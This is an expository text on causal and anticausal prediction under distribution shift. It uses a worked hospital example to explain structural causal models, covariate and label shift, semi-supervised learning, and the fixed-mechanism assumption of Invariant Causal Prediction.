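# Causal and Anticausal Prediction under Distribution Shift: Invariant Causal Prediction and Its Assumptions about the Target Variable

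## Causal models, environments and changes of distribution

Causal prediction means predicting a variable from its causes, and anticausal prediction means predicting it from its effects. A hospital can estimate the severity of a patient's infection both ways, because exposure to the pathogen helps cause the infection and the infection changes blood readings. Both features help predict severity, and ordinary statistical fitting uses any feature that lowers the error on the data at hand. The difference between causes and effects starts to matter under distribution shift, when a model is used in a hospital, year or population where the variables follow a different joint distribution.

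Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP) is a statistical method that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015). It infers causes by searching data from several settings for features whose relation to the predicted variable stays the same throughout. It assumes that nothing has interfered with the process that produces the predicted variable from its direct causes.

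Peters and colleagues call Y, the variable to be predicted, the target variable. In domain adaptation, which deals with moving models between settings, the "target domain" is the new setting in which someone uses the trained predictor. Calling that setting the "deployment environment" avoids confusion between the two uses of "target".

### Prediction and its error

The conditional distribution of Y given X = x, written P(Y | X = x), is the distribution of Y among the cases where X takes the value x. Its mean is the conditional expectation, E[Y | X = x]. A predictor is a function f that turns the features into a guess at Y, and its expected squared error, E[(Y − f(X))²], is the average squared miss over the whole population. For any fixed x that average splits into two parts:

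E[(Y − f(x))² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − f(x))²

The first part does not depend on f, and the second is zero when f(x) equals the conditional expectation. The conditional expectation is therefore the best predictor under squared error, and the remaining error is the scatter of Y around it.

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define the risk of a predictor as its expected loss under a single joint distribution of X and Y. Because this distribution is unknown, a learning algorithm instead minimizes the average loss over a training sample, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). If the analyst combines data from several sources and includes every feature, ERM amounts to pooled regression. The theorems that relate the average training loss to the error on future cases apply only if those cases come from the same distribution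 as the sample. They therefore don't rule out that an image classifier whose training images show cows only on grass will fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

### Structural causal models

A joint distribution records which values occur together. It does not settle what would happen if somebody changed one of the variables, because several causal stories can produce the same distribution. A structural causal model supplies the missing part. It gives each variable an assignment of the form

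Xi := fi(parents of Xi, Ni)

where the parents are the direct causes of Xi and the noise term Ni stands for everything else that affects it. The sign := marks a one-way relation: the right-hand side produces the left, and solving the equation for one of the parents does not give a second causal law. An arrow from every parent to the variable it helps to produce turns the assignments into a causal graph. The descendants of a variable are those that can be reached from it by following arrows, and its ancestors are those from which arrows lead to it. Most authors add two assumptions, that the graph has no cycles and that the noise terms are independent of one another. The second rules out hidden common causes.

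A small linear model, the two-feature example, will do for most purposes:

- X1 has mean zero and variance v.
- Y := X1 + U, where U has mean zero and variance 1.
- X2 := Y + W, where W has mean zero and variance s².

X1, U and W are independent and normally distributed. The graph is X1 → Y → X2, so X1 is the only parent of Y, and X2 is an effect feature, meaning that Y causes it. In the hospital, X1 would be exposure, Y the severity of the infection and X2 the blood reading.

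With independent noise and no cycles, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents, which is the causal factorization. Here it reads

p(x1, y, x2) = p(x1) p(y | x1) p(x2 | y)

The joint distribution can also be factorized in other ways, such as p(x2) p(y | x2) p(x1 | y), but only the causal factorization has a mechanism for each factor, meaning the process that produces one variable from its parents and its noise. Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, illustrates the difference with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, where altitude affects temperature. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude may be much the same in both because the physics is the same. If we instead factorize into the distribution of temperature and that of altitude given temperature,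 neither factor carries over between the countries. Schölkopf also conjectures that real changes usually affect only a few mechanisms at a time, though the mathematics does not guarantee this.

### Interventions and environments

An intervention is a change from outside to one variable's equation or noise, while every other equation stays as it was. Some authors reserve the word for the case where the experimenter forces a variable to a set value, but the softer forms are at least as common in practice. Peters and colleagues define several for linear models. Applied to X2, the blood reading, they look like this:

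- A do-intervention replaces the equation by a constant, X2 := a. The instrument is broken and shows the same number for every patient. The arrow from Y to X2 disappears.
- A shift intervention adds something to the noise, X2 := Y + W + c. The instrument has a calibration error of c.
- A noise-variance intervention rescales the noise, X2 := Y + A·W, so that its variance becomes A²s². The hospital has bought a less precise instrument, or a better one.

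Setting a variable is different from observing it. Suppose v = s² = 1. Among patients whose reading is 3, the average severity is 2, because E[Y | X2] = X2 · (v + 1)/(v + 1 + s²). But if a technician sets the display to 3, the average severity stays at zero.

An environment is a setting with its own joint distribution of features and Y. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the examples of ten countries and of blocks of consecutive dates in an economic time series. He distinguishes the environments in the data from the much larger class in which the predictor has to work, such as all the other countries, or the future. An analyst rarely knows which interventions made the observed environments differ, but ICP requires only a record of which environment each observation came from.

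That record can become a variable. Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, pool the data sets, add one or more columns that describe the source of each row, and treat those columns as extra nodes in the causal graph. If there is a single such node, E, it has an arrow into each variable whose mechanism differs between environments. The simplest case is a randomized trial, where E is the coin flip that assigns the treatment and the trial shows whether there is an arrow from E to the outcome. The coin flip makes two background assumptions believable, that the outcome does not cause E and that E and the outcome share no hidden cause.

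In the two-feature example, an arrow E → X2 represents a new instrument, and an arrow E → X1 represents a more heavily exposed group of patients. An arrow E → Y represents a drug that changes how exposure leads to illness. ICP depends on the fixed-mechanism assumption that there is no arrow E → Y.

A graph also shows which variables are independent given others, by a rule called d-separation. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. A variable is a collider on a path if both of its neighbouring arrows on that path point into it, as C is in A → C ← B. A set S of other variables blocks a path if S contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and S contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. When S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given S, whatever functions and noise distributions the model contains.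 In X1 → Y → X2, for instance, exposure (X1) and blood reading (X2) are dependent, but once severity (Y) is known, exposure gives no further information about the reading. Inferring separation in the graph from independence in the data requires an extra assumption called faithfulness, which excludes effects that happen to cancel exactly.

Mooij and colleagues give an example in which the environment node E helps distinguish two causal explanations. Hours spent on violent computer games correlate with aggressive behavior at school, either because the games cause aggression or because some hidden disposition causes both. Data from a single setting are not enough to tell which. Suppose a government bans the most violent games, and let E record whether a pupil's data come from before or after the ban. If the games cause aggression, the graph is E → games → aggression, so aggression changes with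 the ban, but not among pupils who play the same number of hours. If a hidden disposition explains the whole correlation, the graph is E → games ← disposition → aggression. Hours of play are then a collider, so the ban does not change aggression overall, and aggression depends on E only among pupils who play the same number of hours. This reasoning holds only if the ban affects aggression in no way other than through hours of play and was not a response to aggression.

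### Autonomy and modularity

The idea that a causal relation survives changes elsewhere in the system comes from economics. Haavelmo (1944) illustrated it with a car in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of his monograph on probability in econometrics. Speed tests on a flat, dry road would give a very accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. That relation is good enough for driving, but it can fail as soon as any part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold for each part, whatever happens to the others. Haavelmo called relations like these laws highly autonomous, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by the economist Ragnar Frisch.

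He also formalized the idea. A system of equations can be solved so that each outcome depends only on variables given from outside, and the solved equations describe the data exactly as well as the original ones. If one original equation is replaced, the other originals still hold, but in general the whole solved system changes. Algebra cannot determine which equations are the original ones; finding them, he wrote, "is an art". He also distinguished autonomy from persistence in the data, because how long a relation lasts depends on which changes happen to occur. A fragile relation can look stable for years if nothing changes the part of the system it depends on, so any relation that has held in a handful of observed environments may still be fragile.

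Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces the do-intervention to Haavelmo, who in 1943 worked out the effect of a government policy by modifying the equation for the controlled variable and leaving the others unchanged. In 1960 Strotz and Wold removed the equation altogether, and in the 1990s this became the deletion of arrows in a graph. "Modularity", a term Pearl's work made familiar, means the same as autonomy, namely that one mechanism can be replaced without changing the others. John Aldrich surveyed the history of autonomy in economics in 1989, and Schölkopf cites him for the view, which goes back to Frisch, that the most basic question about any relation is how autonomous it is.

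Economists have also doubted whether the equations stay the same. Robert Lucas blamed the poor forecasts of the macroeconomic models of the 1960s and 1970s on relations that shifted whenever the policy regime did. Pearl replies that a policy's side effects should enter the model together with the policy, and that leaving them out is an error in the question put to the model. This seems logically right, but it helps less with prediction in a new hospital, where we usually don't know which mechanisms have changed.

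### Two predictors for the same variable

A relation that fails when conditions change can also fit past data better than one that continues to hold. Haavelmo's example was a demand function. If prices, incomes and the cost of living happen to follow certain regular paths over the years on record, a linear equation with the wrong coefficients may fit the data more closely than a good approximation to the true demand function. It may then fail at the first price change that departs from those paths.

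The two-feature example has the same character. Let s² = 1 in the training data. Using X1 alone, the best predictor of Y is X1 itself. It misses by U, so its expected squared error is 1. With both features the error falls. Once X1 is known, Y is normal with mean X1 and variance 1, and X2 is a measurement of Y with error variance s². Weighting the two sources by their precision gives

E[Y | X1, X2] = (s²X1 + X2)/(1 + s²), with expected squared error s²/(1 + s²)

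For s² = 1 this is the plain average (X1 + X2)/2. It misses by (U − W)/2, which has variance 0.5.

| Features used | Best predictor when s² = 1 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| X1, the cause | X1 | 1 |
| X2, the effect | X2 · (v + 1)/(v + 2) | (v + 1)/(v + 2) |
| both | (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.5 |

In this environment, the effect feature X2 alone predicts better than the cause X1 for every value of v. An analyst who looks only at training error will therefore always keep X2, and pooled regression with enough data from this environment yields the average of the two features, (X1 + X2)/2. But the weight of one half on X2 depends on the precision of the blood test as well as on the course of the infection. Another hospital may use a different test, so it is unclear whether that hospital should trust X1 or (X1 + X2)/2.

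## Predicting effects from causes and causes from effects

How much the other hospital should trust each feature depends on what differs between the two hospitals. Exposure is a cause of the illness and the blood reading is an effect of it, so different changes make each one a less reliable predictor. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls a prediction problem causal if the features X cause the target Y, and anticausal if Y causes X.

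Most measurement is anticausal prediction, since it infers a cause from its effects. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) gives the examples of chemists who infer a concentration from a near-infrared spectrum and cosmologists who infer the parameters of the universe from maps of gravitational lensing. The data often do not reveal the causal direction, which starts to matter when the distribution changes. If two variables are jointly normal, as severity and the blood reading are in the two-feature example, a linear model with an arrow from Y to X2 and one with an arrow from X2 to Y fit the data from a single environment equally well.

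### Independence of cause and mechanism

Schölkopf and colleagues begin with one cause, one effect and no hidden common cause. The joint distribution is then P(cause) times P(effect | cause). They assume that the mechanism P(effect | cause) contains no information about P(cause), and that if one changes, there is no reason to believe the other does too. Their example is splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and rejoins the copies of its genes. Genomes differ between species, but the basic splicing mechanism may well be the same, so a model that predicts splicing from the genomic sequence might work in a new species.

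Schölkopf and von Kügelgen divide the assumption into a claim about influence, which is modularity, and a claim about information, which is that knowing one mechanism does not help us work out another. Neither claim is about statistical independence between variables. For example, exposure and severity are strongly dependent, but we cannot learn how ill a given exposure makes a person from the spread of exposure among a hospital's patients.

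Prediction in the opposite direction mixes the two factors. Bayes' rule gives

P(cause | effect) = P(effect | cause) P(cause) / P(effect)

and P(effect) is itself an average of P(effect | cause) over P(cause). A change in either factor therefore generally changes P(cause | effect). In the two-feature example, the best prediction of severity from exposure is X1, whatever the variance v of exposure. The best prediction from the blood reading alone is X2 · (v + 1)/(v + 1 + s²), which depends on the mix of patients through v and on the instrument through s². With s² = 1, the coefficient is 2/3 when v = 1 and 5/6 when v = 4, although neither the disease nor the instrument has changed.

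When the variables are not normally distributed, even the shape of the backward relation can change with the distribution of Y. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with X = Y + N, where Y and the noise N are both uniformly distributed. Suppose Y lies between −2 and 2 and N between −1 and 1. The mean of X given Y is Y. The mean of Y given X equals X when X is between −1 and 1, but outside that range its slope falls to one half, because Y cannot go past 2 or −2. If Y ranges from −4 to 4 instead, the slope changes at −3 and 3. For anticausal problems, Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling P(X | Y) first and then using Bayes' rule to obtain P(Y | X).

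The claim about information needs a definition of "information" that applies to distributions. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen use Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Two mechanisms are independent in this sense if knowing the shortest description of one does not allow a shorter description of the other. For a cause and its effect this means, up to a constant,

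K(P(cause, effect)) = K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect | cause))

In the other direction, P(effect) and P(cause | effect) usually share information, so describing them separately takes longer. Suppose the cause is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the effect is its square. The effects then cluster near zero, where the square function is flat. The share of effects below any value t is √t, and the square root is also the function that recovers the cause from the effect. Anyone who knew that the cause was uniform could therefore learn the backward relation from the effects alone. The values of the cause, by contrast, contain no information about the square function.

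### Covariate shift and label shift

Two kinds of distribution shift follow from the independence assumption. If the environment changes only the distribution of the cause, causal prediction faces covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. ("Covariate" is another word for a feature.) Writing P′ for the deployment environment, we have

P′(x, y) = P′(x) P(y | x)

so the conditional expectation of Y given X is the same as before, and the best predictor is too.

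Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a predictor fitted to a limited sample may still need adjusting. Suppose severity rises slowly at low exposure and steeply at high exposure, and the analyst fits a straight line in a hospital where most exposure is low. The line will predict poorly in a heavily exposed town, even though P(Y | X) is the same there. The usual remedy is to weight each training case by P′(x)/P(x), which makes the training sample resemble the new one. The analyst can estimate these weights from features alone, but they don't help with exposures that never occurred in training.

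Many domain adaptation methods assume covariate shift without mentioning causes. von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, observe that this assumption implicitly treats all features as causes of Y. If Y causes X and the environment also acts directly on X, the graph is E → X ← Y. X is then a collider, and conditioning on it makes Y depend on the environment. In the hospital example, a reading of 3 is stronger evidence of severe illness if it comes from a precise instrument than from a noisy one.

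When the environment changes the distribution of Y but not the way Y produces X, anticausal prediction faces label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. Machine learning researchers call the value of Y in a classification problem its label. Schölkopf and colleagues use the older name "prior probability shift". The classifier's output is now wrong, but we can correct it. Bayes' rule in the new environment reads

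P′(y | x) = P(x | y) P′(y) / Σ P(x | y*) P′(y*)

with the sum over all classes y*. By the same rule in the old environment, P(x | y) is proportional to P(y | x)/P(y) for a fixed x. Substituting this gives

P′(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) · P′(y)/P(y)

We therefore multiply each old class probability by the ratio of the new class frequency to the old one, then rescale the results to sum to one.

A diagnostic test is the standard case. Suppose a test detects 90% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people it gives these results:

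| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people with a positive test | 90 | 450 |
| Healthy people with a positive test | 90 | 50 |
| P(disease given a positive test) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| P(disease given a negative test) | 0.012 | 0.1 |

A positive result means a 50% chance of disease in one population and a 90% chance in the other, even though the test is unchanged. The correction gives the 90% figure without a recount. It multiplies the probability of disease, 0.5, by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the probability of health, also 0.5, by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The products are 2.5 and 0.28, and 2.5 is 90% of their sum.

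The correction requires the new prevalence, which we can sometimes work out from unlabelled cases. If the prevalence is π, the share of positive tests is q = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = (q − 0.1)/0.8. For example, if half of all tests are positive, half of the people are sick. Schölkopf and colleagues state that, in general, this method requires different distributions of Y to lead to different distributions of X. A test that flagged sick and healthy people equally often would not meet this condition.

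The calculation also requires that the test has not changed. A positive rate of 50% could also arise at the old prevalence of 10% if the false positive rate had risen from 10% to about 46%. P(disease | positive) would then be 0.18 instead of 0.9. We cannot tell from the positive rate alone which has happened. For continuous variables with additive noise, Schölkopf and colleagues sketch some ways to find out whether the cause or the mechanism has changed, but they call them "rough ideas", and these methods depend on strong assumptions about the shapes of the distributions.

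### What unlabelled cases can add

Independence of cause and mechanism also affects whether semi-supervised learning can work, even when the distribution does not shift. Semi-supervised learning tries to improve a predictor by using unlabelled cases, which are often plentiful because labels are harder to obtain than features. An analyst might have a hundred cases with both X and Y and a hundred thousand with only X. The unlabelled cases allow a very accurate estimate of P(X), but they help predict Y only if P(X) is connected to P(Y | X). In causal prediction, P(X) is the distribution of the cause and P(Y | X) is the mechanism, and by assumption neither contains information about the other. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore predicted that semi-supervised learning would not help in causal problems. It may help in anticausal problems and in those where a hidden variable causes both X and Y.

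In the hospital example, if blood readings fall into two clumps, the clumps are probably the infected and the uninfected patients, and a few labelled cases are enough to tell which is which. But we cannot tell from a list of exposures, however long, how ill anybody became. Schölkopf notes that the usual justifications for semi-supervised learning fit the case where the label causes the features. The cluster assumption, for instance, is that points in the same cluster of P(X) share a label, which we would expect if the label produced the cluster.

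Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, use a Bayesian argument to derive the prediction that unlabelled cases don't help in learning the mechanism from cause to effect. Let θ describe the distribution of the cause and ψ the mechanism. If the prior factorizes into p(θ)p(ψ), then so does the posterior, and its factor for ψ depends only on the labelled cases. If the prior links θ and ψ, unlabelled cases can seem to help. In one of their examples, the effect is the cause plus noise, θ is the mean of the cause, and ψ is the mean of the noise. The joint prior is normal, with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.75. An analyst who learns from unlabelled cases that θ = 1 will raise the expected value of ψ from 0 to 0.75, but only because of the correlation assumed in the prior.

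Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, calculated how quickly the excess error (the error above its minimum) shrinks with m labelled training cases and n unlabelled cases from the deployment environment. In causal problems it shrinks at the rate k/m regardless of n, where k is the number of parameters in the mechanism, and it never vanishes if P(Y | X) differs between the environments. In anticausal problems with k′ classes and no shift, the rate is (k′ + 1)/(m + n), so at this level of approximation unlabelled cases reduce the error as much as labelled ones. Under label shift the rate is 1/n + k′/(m + n), because only the unlabelled cases provide information about the new class frequencies.

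These rates hold only if the analyst knows the family of distributions in advance and the unlabelled data determine its parameters. For some mixtures, the data do not determine the parameters. Even when they do, the analyst may be able to distinguish two groups without knowing which one is sick.

The word "futile" also needs qualifying, as von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) explain in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*. Unlabelled causes show which values of x are common, although they do not improve the estimate of P(Y | X) at any given x. An analyst who fits a straight line to a curved relation can use this information to make the line fit well where x is common, which can reduce the average error in a causal problem too.

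### The evidence from benchmarks

Schölkopf and colleagues used only published results, from three comparisons of semi-supervised and ordinary learning. They sorted the data sets by causal direction and looked at where the unlabelled cases had helped. The first comparison had eight data sets, only one of them causal. Some of its methods also used the test inputs during training, which could improve their results regardless of causal direction.

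The next comparison was cleaner. It tested six ordinary classifiers on 26 classification data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection often used for benchmarks. The semi-supervised method was self-training, in which a classifier labels the unlabelled cases itself and then trains again on the result, so each classifier served as its own control. Self-training did not significantly reduce the error on the causal data sets, of which there were only three, but it did reduce the error on several of the anticausal or confounded ones.

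The last comparison covered regression on 31 data sets. Schölkopf and colleagues classed seven of them as anticausal and nine as causal before analysing the results. Unlabelled data lowered the error on all seven anticausal data sets (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p = 0.0156), but usually brought little improvement on the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523).

With seven data sets, 0.0156 is the smallest p-value that a two-sided test of this kind can produce (2 in 2⁷), so it means that all seven improved but does not measure by how much. A p-value of 0.65 from nine data sets is weak evidence that unlabelled data have no effect. Finding a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in the other does not test the difference between the groups.

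Another weakness is that the classification of the benchmark and UCI data sets is subjective, as the authors acknowledge. They put a classification data set in the anticausal or confounded group if at least one feature was an effect of the target, and they counted a data set as causal if they believed that the dependence was mainly due to X causing Y. Many data sets were too unclear to classify. The results agree with the hypothesis, but the experiment had little chance of refuting it.

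Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, repeated the comparison with more cases, taken from published work on language tasks. Semi-supervised learning brought an average improvement of 0.04% in 55 causal cases and 1.70% in 50 anticausal ones, and this time they tested the difference between the two groups (p = 0.011). But the standard deviation among the causal cases was 4.23, so many results must have been several points better or worse than the average. Causal direction seems to affect how useful unlabelled data is, but to be a poor guide to any single task. Jin and colleagues also warn of selection bias, since researchers put more effort into some tasks than others.

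The study also covered adaptation to a new domain with a few labelled examples, which should be easier in the causal direction because the mechanism carries over. The average gain was 5.18 in 22 causal cases and 1.26 in 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023).

A controlled experiment encrypted English text with a simple letter substitution and set the causal direction by adding noise to either the ciphertext or the English, which made the noisy side the effect. Unlabelled text raised the translation score by 2 to 4 points in the causal direction and by 38 points in the anticausal direction. The anticausal models had more room to improve because they started at about 8 points, compared with 17 to 19 for the causal models, but they also finished far ahead.

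### Cases where the direction is unclear

Classifying data sets as causal or anticausal is difficult partly because the same features and labels can stand in either causal order. Schölkopf and colleagues use handwritten digits as their example of anticausal prediction. Here the label is the digit the writer intends to write, such as a 7, and this intention causes the hand movement that produces the image.

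But a data set may instead contain the judgment of an annotator who looked at the image afterwards, in which case the image causes the label. Jin and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for texts sorted by intent. The problem is anticausal if the author states the intent before writing, and causal if other people annotate the finished text. In question answering, the direction differs between well-known data sets. Annotators for SQuAD wrote questions to fit a given passage, so the answer came first. Natural Questions started from real search queries, and the answers came later.

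The two interpretations of a digit's label lead to different predictions under shift. For example, 7s might become more common at a post office where some strokes could be either a 1 or a 7. If the label is the digit the writer intended, this is label shift, and the predicted probability that such a stroke is a 7 should go up. If the label is the digit chosen by an annotator who sees one image at a time, P(label | image) doesn't change, and correcting for label shift would make the predictions worse.

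Whether a digit's label records the writer's intention or the annotator's judgement matters less for the use of unlabelled data than one might expect. Unlabelled images of digits cluster by what their writers intended. Annotators mostly recover that intention, so their labels follow the same clusters, even though the image causes the annotator's label. Independence of cause and mechanism fails here because people learn to write so that others can read them, and learn to read from what others write. The annotation process alone therefore does not show that unlabelled images are useless.

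Medical records raise the same problem. If Y is the infection itself, the blood reading is an effect of Y. If Y is the diagnosis a doctor entered in the patient's file after looking at the blood reading, the reading is a cause of Y. A column called "disease" can contain either the infection or the diagnosis.

### Problems with both causes and effects

Most medical prediction is partly causal and partly anticausal. Age, smoking and family history are possible causes of a disease, while symptoms and test results are its effects. The hospital's problem is also mixed, and the best predictor from both features was (s²X1 + X2)/(1 + s²). The variance v of exposure does not appear in this formula, so the predictor stays the same in a more exposed population, but a new instrument changes its weights. *Semi-Generative Modelling* gives the general argument. If a shift affects only the distribution of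 the causes, P(Y | causes, effects) stays the same, because it depends only on the mechanisms of Y and of the effect features, which are unchanged. Covariate shift can therefore hold with effect features present, provided that the environment does not act on them directly.

In the mixed case, the useful information in unlabelled data lies in P(effects | causes), the distribution of the effect features among cases with the same causes, according to von Kügelgen and colleagues' analysis of the conditional cluster assumption. In the two-feature example, X2 = X1 + U + W, so the difference X2 − X1 has variance 1 + s², which the new hospital can measure without knowing anyone's true severity. If the variance is 5, then s² = 4, and the best predictor there is (4X1 + X2)/5, with an expected squared error of 0.8. The error is 1 using exposure alone and 1.25 using the old average of the two features.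 This works only because U still has variance 1. If the mechanism of Y may also have changed, the same measurement no longer determines s².

Von Kügelgen and colleagues turned the idea into algorithms. Their conditional self-learning method fits one function from causes to effects for each class, then assigns each unlabelled case to the class whose function fits it better. They tested it on two medical data sets with 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled cases per run. On the diabetes data, accuracy rose from 62.6% for ordinary logistic regression to 65.9%. On the heart disease data it rose from 52.6% to 71.9%, but a standard semi-supervised method that ignores causal structure reached 74.6%. Two of their other algorithms, which assume a particular form for the distributions, were slightly less accurate than logistic regression on the heart disease data. Splitting features into causes and effects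 can therefore improve accuracy, but a wrong assumption about the distributions can cancel the improvement. The researchers also had to sort the features into causes and effects themselves.

Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, extend the approach to graphs that do not divide neatly into causes and effects. They use unlabelled data to help learn a model of the whole causal graph, then use the model to generate artificial labelled cases for training.

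### Independence as a postulate

Everything so far depends on the independence of cause and mechanism, which nobody has proved. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that their paper proves no theorems. It is also easy to think of exceptions. Jin and colleagues mention a teacher who knows the class and adjusts the questions to suit it. Two mechanisms may have evolved together, or a hidden common cause may shape both P(X) and P(Y | X). In the hospital, a rise in heavily exposed patients might lead the management to open a special ward, which would change how ill a given exposure makes people.

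Schölkopf argues that the assumption is usually right and that we already depend on it. His example is the Beuchet chair, an optical illusion in which two separate objects look like a single chair from one particular viewpoint. We see a chair because our visual system assumes that the object and the viewpoint are independent. The illusion is possible because this assumption can fail, but someone has to build the objects and choose the viewpoint carefully to make that happen. He also compares the assumption to the belief that the laws of physics do not change over time. It yields a version of the second law of thermodynamics when applied to the initial state of a physical system and the laws that govern its motion.

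This argument is convincing for physical processes but less so for institutions, where people watch the causes and adjust the mechanisms in response.

A little direct evidence for independence comes from outside physics. Jin and colleagues compressed six sets of translated sentences in both directions, treating the original text as the cause and the translation as the effect. Independence implies that the causal direction should give the shorter total description, and it did in five of the six sets. The exception was French translated into English, one of the smaller sets. Jin and colleagues know of no established way to calculate the statistical significance of such a result.

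One of the claims about influence and information can hold without the other. The argument about unlabelled data uses the claim about information, which is hard to check and which the digit annotators seem to violate. Stable prediction under covariate shift needs only the claim about influence, that whatever changed the distribution of the causes did not change P(Y | X). The annotators can meet that condition even though they learned to read from other people's handwriting, as long as they keep reading in the same way.

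## Why the distribution of Y given its direct causes stays fixed

ICP, too, needs only the claim about influence, and only for the mechanism of Y. Its fixed-mechanism assumption is that P(Y | parents of Y) is the same in all environments considered, and anyone who wants to use the predictor elsewhere has to count the deployment environment among them. In a structural causal model, where Y := f(parents of Y, N), it follows from three premises:

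1. The function f is the same in every environment.
2. The noise N has the same distribution in every environment.
3. In every environment, N is independent of the parents of Y.

### The proof

Proposition 1 of Peters and colleagues covers linear models without cycles in which interventions may act on any variable except Y. In environment e, the equation for Y is then

Yᵉ = Σ βⱼ Xⱼᵉ + εᵉ, with the sum over the parents of Y

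An intervention on another variable changes only that variable's equation or noise, so the coefficients βⱼ and the distribution of εᵉ are the same in every environment e. The parents of Y are determined by their own noise terms and those of their ancestors. Because the graph has no cycles, Y is not one of those ancestors, so εᵉ is independent of the parents. When the parents take fixed values x, the sum is therefore a constant and the distribution of εᵉ is unchanged. Y is that constant plus a draw from the same noise distribution in every environment.

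The argument does not require linearity. With a general function f, the distribution of Y given parents x is the distribution of f(x, N), which is also the same in every environment. Bühlmann states the result in this general form and traces it to Haavelmo's 1943 work.

The proposition holds for any distribution of the features. Interventions may even add or remove arrows among the variables other than Y. Some noise terms can also depend on one another, as long as the noise of Y is independent of the noise of its ancestors. For example, an unmeasured variable that affects both severity and the blood reading does not change P(Y | X1) if its own distribution stays the same.

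In the two-feature example, Y := X1 + U, so Y given X1 is always normal with mean X1 and variance 1. When s² rises from 1 to 9, the best weights for predicting Y from X1 and X2 together change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1).

| Environment | Y given X1 | Best weights on (X1, X2) | Error of X1 | Error of (X1 + X2)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, v = 1, s² = 1 | normal, mean X1, variance 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
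| More varied exposure, v = 4 | the same | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noisier instrument, s² = 9 | the same | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Broken instrument, X2 = 0 for everyone | the same | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.25 |

The error of predicting from X1 is constant here because the noise is simply added to X1. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) point out in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that the error is not constant in general. If severity varies more among heavily exposed patients, the average error is higher in a heavily exposed town, even though no other function of exposure would predict better there.

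The people whose outcomes the model predicts may also cause changes. Suppose an insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features, which affect claims, and its color, which is only correlated with claims. Customers who see the prices may choose another color and get a lower premium without changing their risk. If the insurer uses only the causes of claims, customers can lower the premium only by changing one of those causes.

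### What happens when a premise fails

Suppose severity has a second direct cause X3, the dose of another pathogen that heavily exposed patients also tend to pick up:

Y := X1 + X3 + U, X3 := X1 + V

where U and V are independent noise terms with variance 1. An analyst who has no data on X3 sees Y = 2X1 + V + U, so the slope on X1 is 2. Another hospital controls the second pathogen in such a way that X3 no longer depends on X1, and there the slope is 1. If X1 and X3 both have mean zero and variance 1 in that hospital, the old predictor 2X1 has an expected squared error of 3, compared with 2 for X1. Given both causes, Y is normal with mean X1 + X3 and variance 1 in either hospital.

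Every real data set lacks some causes of Y, and the noise N stands for all of them, so the premises about N are claims about unmeasured causes. Peters and colleagues show that a hidden parent of Y is harmless if nobody intervenes on it or its ancestors and no open path connects it to the observed parents. X3 fails the second condition because X1 causes X3.

Y's relationship to a more distant ancestor can change even when its relationship to its parents does not. Suppose crowding C causes exposure X1, with X1 := C + noise. The slope of severity on crowding is then 1. Better ventilation might change the mechanism to X1 := 0.5C + noise, which halves that slope but leaves the distribution of severity given exposure unchanged. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the mechanism of one variable other than Y changes, P(Y | parents of Y)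 stays the same, but the distribution of Y given an ancestor of that variable may change. (Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution that a stream of data comes from.) An ancestor still works when the change happens further upstream. For instance, if towns differ only in how crowded they are, the distribution of severity given crowding is the same in all of them.

A hidden common cause of Y and one of its parents makes the noise depend on that parent. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a treatment X, recovery Y and an unrecorded severity C. Severely ill patients are more likely to get the treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of severity changes, P(Y | X) may change too, although the treatment works exactly as before on a patient of given severity. The recovery rate in a randomized trial would generally change as well, because it averages over severity:

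P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, c) P(c), summed over all levels c

P(Y | X) can also change even when the mix of severity stays the same. If a hospital starts to assign the treatment at random, treated patients are no longer sicker than the rest, and their recovery rate goes up. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) makes the same point about linear models, where the regression coefficients on the true parents can differ between environments even though the coefficients in the equation for Y stay the same. Some weaker forms of invariance still hold when there is a hidden common cause.

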